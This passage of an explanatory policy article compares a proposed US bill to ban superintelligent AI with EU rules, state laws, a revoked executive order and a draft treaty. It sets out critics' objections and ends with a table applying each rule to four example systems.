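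TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* raises a harder version of the problem, because computers have outperformed people at certain specialised tasks for decades and regulators would have to decide when a system had become better than people at too many. Attempts to measure AGI have shown that the answer can depend on which tasks the testers include and how they weight them. A company whose managers could face prison would want to know the list of tasks in advance, but it could then design a model to fall just short of the threshold.

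Reason objects mainly to the list of precursor traits. The bill's sponsors claim in their own press release that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the list. By that description, the bill would already outlaw leading models. Reason also objects that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement, and that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

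By contrast, Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Both accounts could be right, because an older or weaker chatbot might have none of the six traits. But Reason's objection is persuasive for the most capable current agents. The precursor rule could stop work on systems that companies already use, although the bill's title suggests a ban on a future technology.

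The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supports regulation, praised the bill's sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that it wanted "a more measured approach". Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

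The bill has not left committee, and its chances in the Republican-controlled Congress were always poor. Bills that haven't passed expire when a Congress ends, but TechRadar reports that Sanders intends to revive this one when the new Congress meets in January. Casar has also proposed a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement. Reason reports that he said in November it might attract some Republicans. Such a bill would not need to specify how many tasks make a system superintelligent, but it would still need to set a limit on how much a system can help with AI research.

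### Four systems under each rule

The table applies the rules to CheXNet, AlphaZero's chess program, the largest version of Evo 2, and a hypothetical general agent. The agent runs on a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue. No court or regulator has decided these cases, so the entries are best estimates. The results for CheXNet and the agent are mostly consistent across the rules, while those for Evo 2 vary the most.

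| Rule | X-ray classifier | Chess engine | Biological design tool | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Exempt | Exempt | Probably exempt | Covered |
| EU presumption of systemic risk, above 10²⁵ FLOP | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| EU high-risk duties | Covered from August 2028 | Exempt | Exempt if solely for scientific research | Depends on its use |
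| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| 2023 US executive order (revoked) | Exempt | Exempt | Developer had to report it | Developer had to report it |
| MIRI's draft treaty, for new training | Allowed without approval | Close to the line for approval | Prohibited by its scale | Prohibited |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Exempt | Exempt | Banned if it gives enough help with weapon design | Development paused, and banned if it has any precursor trait |
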